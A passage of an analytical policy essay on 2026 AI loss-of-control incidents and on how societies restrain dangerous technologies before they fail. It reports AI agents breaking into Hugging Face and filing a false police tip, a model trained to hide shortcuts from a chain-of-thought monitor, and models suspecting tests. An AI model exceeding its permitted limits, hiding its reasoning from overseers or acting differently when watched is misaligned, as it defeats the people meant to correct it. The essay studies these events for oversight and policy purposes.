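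Its remedy does not fit the July failure well either. OpenAI could have stopped the test on June 27, but the staff on call decided not to, and no rule told them to stop when they were unsure. Under a rule OpenAI has since written, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the *Challenger* launch. The rule will be hard to keep to if most alarms are false, since each pause delays work and staff will get used to needless interruptions. It also applies at only one company. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that the industry has no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

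The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents on an organization's network, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Gottheimer compares this to giving every agent a driver's license. A hospital could use these standards to find agents that its staff or suppliers had installed, but an agent that had broken in would not be registered.

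OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, which Anthropic disclosed less than two months later, because neither involved getting past anyone's security. Reformers who respond to the last failure usually wait longer than that before a different one exposes the gap.

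By late November the kill switch bill was still in committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). The FRONTIER Act was also unfinished, though in August a House member had pressed for new language on containing AI systems and a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill's hardest problem was whether federal rules should override stronger state laws. That dispute was older than the break-in, which did not settle it, just as the poisonings of 1937 did not settle the older fights over the drug bill. The original bill would have stopped states from adding certain requirements. Trahan's November outline would let them add those requirements, but no revised text had followed by November 26.

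It is too early to call Congress slow. Only four and a half months had passed by early December, while the drug law took more than eight months after the first reports of deaths. Democrats won the House in the November elections and will control it from January, with Lieu as one of their leaders.

OpenAI paused only reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for success, and only on the latest models intended for release. On August 26, the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones resumed. Astra's delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by December. A two-week pause can still be useful if engineers use it to fix something, and OpenAI did tighten its test environments and extend its monitoring, but once again the company itself judged whether its fixes were adequate.

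### Counting near misses

The October guidance comes closest to what was needed after the July incident. NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if they affect nobody outside the company. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, because those have a different cause.

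The definitions give different results for the same events. Some of these results are uncertain because nobody has tested the bill or the guidance on a real case.

| Event | SB 53 | Kill switch bill | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get online, May | Not covered | Probably not covered | Control incident |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Not covered, according to the state | Doubtful | Control incident |
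| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably a control incident |

Under the guidance, companies should also preserve evidence, work out what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. On July 5 OpenAI's security staff did some of this, but they erased the agents' messages and restarted the tests without understanding the messages.

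But the guidance is voluntary. The task force has said that developers must report, and it has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. Hoefer also argues that a candid report would help plaintiffs and prosecutors, because it would record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. NASA's confidential reporting program eased this problem in aviation, but nobody has offered AI companies or their employees a similar arrangement. Without one, companies will probably report incidents that are about to become public anyway and hesitate to report others.

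### What a model's reasoning can reveal

Investigators could reconstruct the July break-in in such detail largely because the agents had written down what they were doing. Models like these write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI now requires software to monitor that text whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation, so much of its new protection depends on the text being accurate and complete.

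*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, which would have looked like progress to anyone reading the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning alone could have caught at most 64 percent of shortcuts, down from 89 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A less careful company could make the same mistake without noticing, or do it on purpose because the results look good.

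Models have also become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model was in fact being tested, and its suspicion does not prove that it would have behaved differently elsewhere. Still, if a model might behave better when it suspects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. In the summer incidents, Anthropic's models mistook real companies for part of a simulation. A model that often thinks it is in a test may sometimes be careless for that reason.

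### Did the warning work?

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot," and in some respects it was a good one. The harm was small. Hugging Face and OpenAI each independently detected part of the activity within about a week of the break-in, whereas the SolarWinds intrusion lasted about 15 months. Three of OpenAI's competitors disclosed incidents of their own. When *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the news on July 22, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was calling for more regulation, but both were by August 21.

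Some outside experts were less reassured. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wanted the break-in to be a wake-up call, saying that more powerful agents were coming soon and that society did not know how to make them fully safe. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's testing and thought the company's talk of a highly isolated system was either an excuse or marketing. The think tank CNAS (2026) predicted on July 27 that similar incidents would follow and that later failures would do far more damage. The first prediction came true in August, when an Anthropic model was filing visa applications after the Hugging Face break-in had been in the news for weeks.

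The break-in was also unusually easy to detect. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and the agents had earlier crashed one of OpenAI's own services. They wrote to one another in plain language, and their target was a technology company whose staff knew how to spot an intrusion. By contrast, the Philadelphia police received a single false tip, and nobody realized where it had come from for about two months. A more capable agent might be quieter, and Google's result shows that training can unintentionally make a model less open about what it is doing. So although the July incident is good evidence that clumsy agents get caught, it is weak evidence that the next serious failure will be as easy to notice.

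The response has also been strongest where one company could act alone. A Google DeepMind employee who had signed a petition asking Washington for a way to slow the AI race doubted that other companies, xAI in particular, would voluntarily follow OpenAI's pause, according to The Next Web. OpenAI warns that many other models will soon be able to do what its agents did, including open models that anyone can download, which its policy chief says are only months behind. A developer cannot shut down a model that strangers are running on their own computers, so a kill switch law would have to take effect before models with these abilities are available to download.

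## What can be done when the first failure may be final

Legislators who want to stop a dangerous model before strangers can download it cannot wait for a failure to show them what to write into law. The same is true of any danger whose first occurrence might leave nobody able to respond. People have sometimes handled such dangers well, even without a past failure as evidence.

### What waiting is worth

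In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) asked when someone should develop a stretch of wilderness whose future value is uncertain. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness if it turns out to have been worth more undeveloped. This difference strengthens the case for waiting, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines the "quasi-option value" of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more during the delay.

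Suppose a company could launch a new technology today. There is a 95 percent chance that it is safe and brings a gain of 100, and a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe and causes a loss of 1,000. Waiting a year cuts the gain to 90, but tests during that year may show that the technology is unsafe, in which case the company drops it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
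| Wait, and tests catch every unsafe case | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |
| Wait, and tests catch a fifth of them | 0.95 × 90 − 0.04 × 1,000 | 45.5 |
| Wait, and tests catch none | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 35.5 |

If the tests catch only 20 percent of the unsafe cases, waiting is barely worthwhile, and below 19 percent the company should launch today. A delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it, so anyone who proposes one should be able to say what people will learn.

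The answer changes when the possible loss is enormous. If the unsafe case brings a loss of 100,000, launching today has an expected loss of about 4,900. Waiting for tests reduces the expected loss, but launching afterward is still worse than giving up the technology unless the tests catch more than 98 percent of unsafe cases.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Wildavsky, who defends trial and error, assumes instead that people discover dangers mainly by using things. On his assumption, the company should launch at a tenth of full scale and watch. If the technology is safe, the company gains 10 this year and 81 from the rest later. If it is unsafe, the company loses 100 and stops. The expected result is 81.45, almost as good as learning everything in advance. But this works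 only if a tenth of the launch does a tenth of the damage. If an unsafe version does all its damage at any scale, the small launch is worth 36.45, less than launching everything today. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a superintelligence would do all its damage even in a small launch.

### Keeping mistakes correctable

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse asked why toxic chemicals, nuclear power and similar technologies had produced close calls in the United States but no civilian catastrophe. Trial and error looked badly suited to these technologies because a mistake could affect the whole planet and might be irreversible. Evidence of harm could also take decades to appear, as it did with the pesticide DDT, and the 60,000 chemicals in commercial use were too many to watch closely.

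Morone and Woodhouse found elements of a sensible system, though they had expected to find that regulators had done badly. Regulators limited the damage an accident could do, since they could not foresee them all, and in some cases assumed the worst outcome instead of the most likely one. They tested before release where they could, tried to rank the dangers, and learned from whatever still went wrong.

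Even plain trial and error did better than Morone and Woodhouse had thought possible. Beekeepers began losing bees to farm sprays in the 1870s, and by the 1890s agricultural experts were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming. Trial and error was much slower in other cases, and by the 1920s soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic. Morone and Woodhouse admit that the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably expect. This is the weak point of their case, because the good record is consistent with luck as well as with their strategies.

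In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. By the time governments acted on leaded gasoline, for example, carmakers had designed engines around it. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he wanted people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could undo at little cost.

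His test distinguishes between AI decisions that otherwise look alike. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

Collingridge's dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that societies manage risks better when they understand how the harm would come about, even if the technology is new. The best-known cases of control before a disaster fit this finding, though imperfectly.

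### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this practically impossible, and further calculations during the war supported his conclusion. In a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues concluded that the losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. They also wrote that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

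The Manhattan Project physicists had a theory they trusted, and only a few people had to agree. Holding back seemed dangerous because they thought Germany might build the bomb first. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. We don't know whether the government would have stopped the project on his word, because it never had to decide.

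The calculation could have contained a mistake like the one behind the Castle Bravo forecast. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in 2010. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and when there is a mistake the true chance is 1 percent. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Below some level, a lower estimate gives people almost no information, and they would do better to have someone else check the work.

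### Asilomar

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. Researchers apparently complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

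Nobody at Asilomar had a reliable theory of how dangerous the experiments were. Restraint was fairly easy, however, because it delayed most researchers by only months and a few public agencies funded most of the work. The delay also gave scientists time to study the danger. Government scientists later put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the combination far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s. Morone and Woodhouse describe thousands of experiments without a known health problem, and they consider this the closest any of their cases came to a complete system for averting catastrophe.

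The record would also be perfect if the experiments had been harmless all along. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it for roughly that reason. The organizers may have made a more serious error by leaving biological weapons off the agenda, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a large secret weapons program that would use the same techniques. Voluntary restraint among scientists who knew and trusted one another could not bind laboratories they did not know existed.

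### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins, for example, consist of "left-handed" building blocks. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The scientists thought such an organism could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could recall it once it had spread. They judged that making one was probably at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

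Meetings followed in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Few people defended making a whole mirror organism, and debate shifted to the intermediate steps, especially making a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. Some chemists want one because mirror molecules last longer in the body and might make good drugs.

The warning about mirror bacteria fits the favorable conditions best. The danger follows from well-understood chemistry, few laboratories could attempt the work, and almost nothing would be lost by giving up the organism, because its useful parts can be made without it. The theory could still be wrong, since mirror bacteria might find too little to eat, and some drug research would then have suffered needlessly. It would also be a mistake to rely on the number of capable laboratories staying small. The physicists in 1945 needed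 one correct answer, but restraint over mirror bacteria has to hold every year while the work becomes easier. Anyone who wants such a weapon can also learn from the published warning that it might be possible.

Three cases are a small sample. They are also a biased one, because if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to record it as a failure of theory.

### Thresholds for AI

AI does worse on each of these conditions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent" at best. There is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine its makers' control, and a model may score well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Few companies work at the frontier, but makers of open models are some months behind, and a leading company that holds back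 could lose its lead.

Companies have tried to make up for the missing theory with capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which safeguards it must have ready before going further if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced the idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, and OpenAI and Google then adopted their own versions. Staged scaling adds regular checks, such as the new tests Anthropic's first policy promised each time the effective computing power behind its models had grown fourfold.

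Because tests are periodic and safeguards take time to build, the warning line must be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests every three months, needs four months to prepare safeguards, and the relevant ability doubles every two months. In the worst case, the ability passes the line just after a test, and the safeguards are not ready until seven months later. The ability grows about elevenfold in that time, so the line must be at about an eleventh of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every month, the line must be at 1/128 of that level, where a test may be unable to distinguish a model approaching danger from a harmless one.

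The Institute for Security and Technology intends its five levels of severity as triggers of this kind for governments. At Level 3, several warning signs have converged, but people can still reverse the situation. At Level 4 they no longer can, and the system may be hiding its behavior and working against the safeguards. A trigger for drastic action therefore has to be at Level 3 or below. SB 53 sets its trigger too late, mostly after a death or injury. Companies could also use near misses as triggers, as long as someone scores them by how close they came to disaster.

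### Anthropic's promise to pause

A trigger agreed in advance is useful mainly because it rules out reconsidering later. Anthropic had promised to slow down or stop on its own if it could not adequately assure itself that a model's risks were acceptable, but the third version of its scaling policy dropped that promise in February 2026. The company argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards. It now relies more on public risk reports, which outsiders review. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also wrote that Anthropic's example influences the industry far more when the company is at the frontier.

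That may be true, but it is an argument against ever stopping first, which is what the promise was about. Outsiders can rely little on a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, as testers learn what their tests measure. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a revision from one made because a model was about to cross the threshold.

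### What the outside reviewers found

Anthropic's August risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR assessed that claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

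Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, the reasoning matters more than the conclusion. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, that conclusion will stop holding as models improve, and someone has to notice when it does.

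Outsiders may be slow to notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated November 5, agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, outsiders took nearly four months to say so publicly, about as long as the safeguards took in the example above.

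In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In a separate review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's confidence therefore came partly from trial and error.

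Better access does not fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. But outsiders cannot check the case for them, and the physicists' case about the atmosphere is convincing today because anyone can check it.

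### What to do with the time

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a determined group of agents might do. He fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say how to use the extra time. Models were then too weak to misbehave in instructive ways, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

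This is Arrow and Fisher's argument applied to AI, and it has the same weakness. The delay is justified only if what researchers learn from today's models also applies to the models they are worried about. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. Amodei also gives no failure rate, so nobody can say whether another year of research would catch a fifth of the unsafe cases or nearly all of them.

His plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee, as supervisors do at large banks. Anthropic has committed to this step. Democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, and later coordinate with authoritarian countries. Cotra worries that the plan gets ahead of the science, because an auditor can verify a company's safety claim only if the claim is precise enough to be proven wrong.

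### What restraint costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay also harms people, and a decision rule can easily leave them out because nobody can name them in advance.

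Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rival will launch much the same technology today and that an unsafe version would harm everyone. If the technology is unsafe, a company that waits suffers the loss anyway, so waiting gives it 35.5 even with perfect tests, the same as if it had learned nothing, while launching today gives 45. Two companies could therefore both launch even though each would prefer to wait. If the two technologies would fail independently, one company's decision to wait still cuts the chance of disaster from 9.75 percent to 5 percent. It is unclear which case better describes AI, because competing models are similar in some ways and different in others.

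Rivals have begun to reach some agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. The United States and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the same objection to Amodei's plan, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both welcomed. He agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and is about to sell shares to the public, which makes its chief executive a poor choice to set the speed.

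Rules that come before any failure may also guard against the wrong one. Wildavsky would have distrusted Amodei's forecast about the internet on principle, and the Asilomar precautions were probably stricter than the experiments deserved. NIH could correct that mistake easily because it had issued guidelines that it could revise as evidence arrived, and because the researchers bound by them had good reason to produce the evidence. Strict limits on AI could loosen in the same way if regulators were willing to relax a rule when nothing had gone wrong, but they may not be, since American airports kept the shoe rule for nineteen years.
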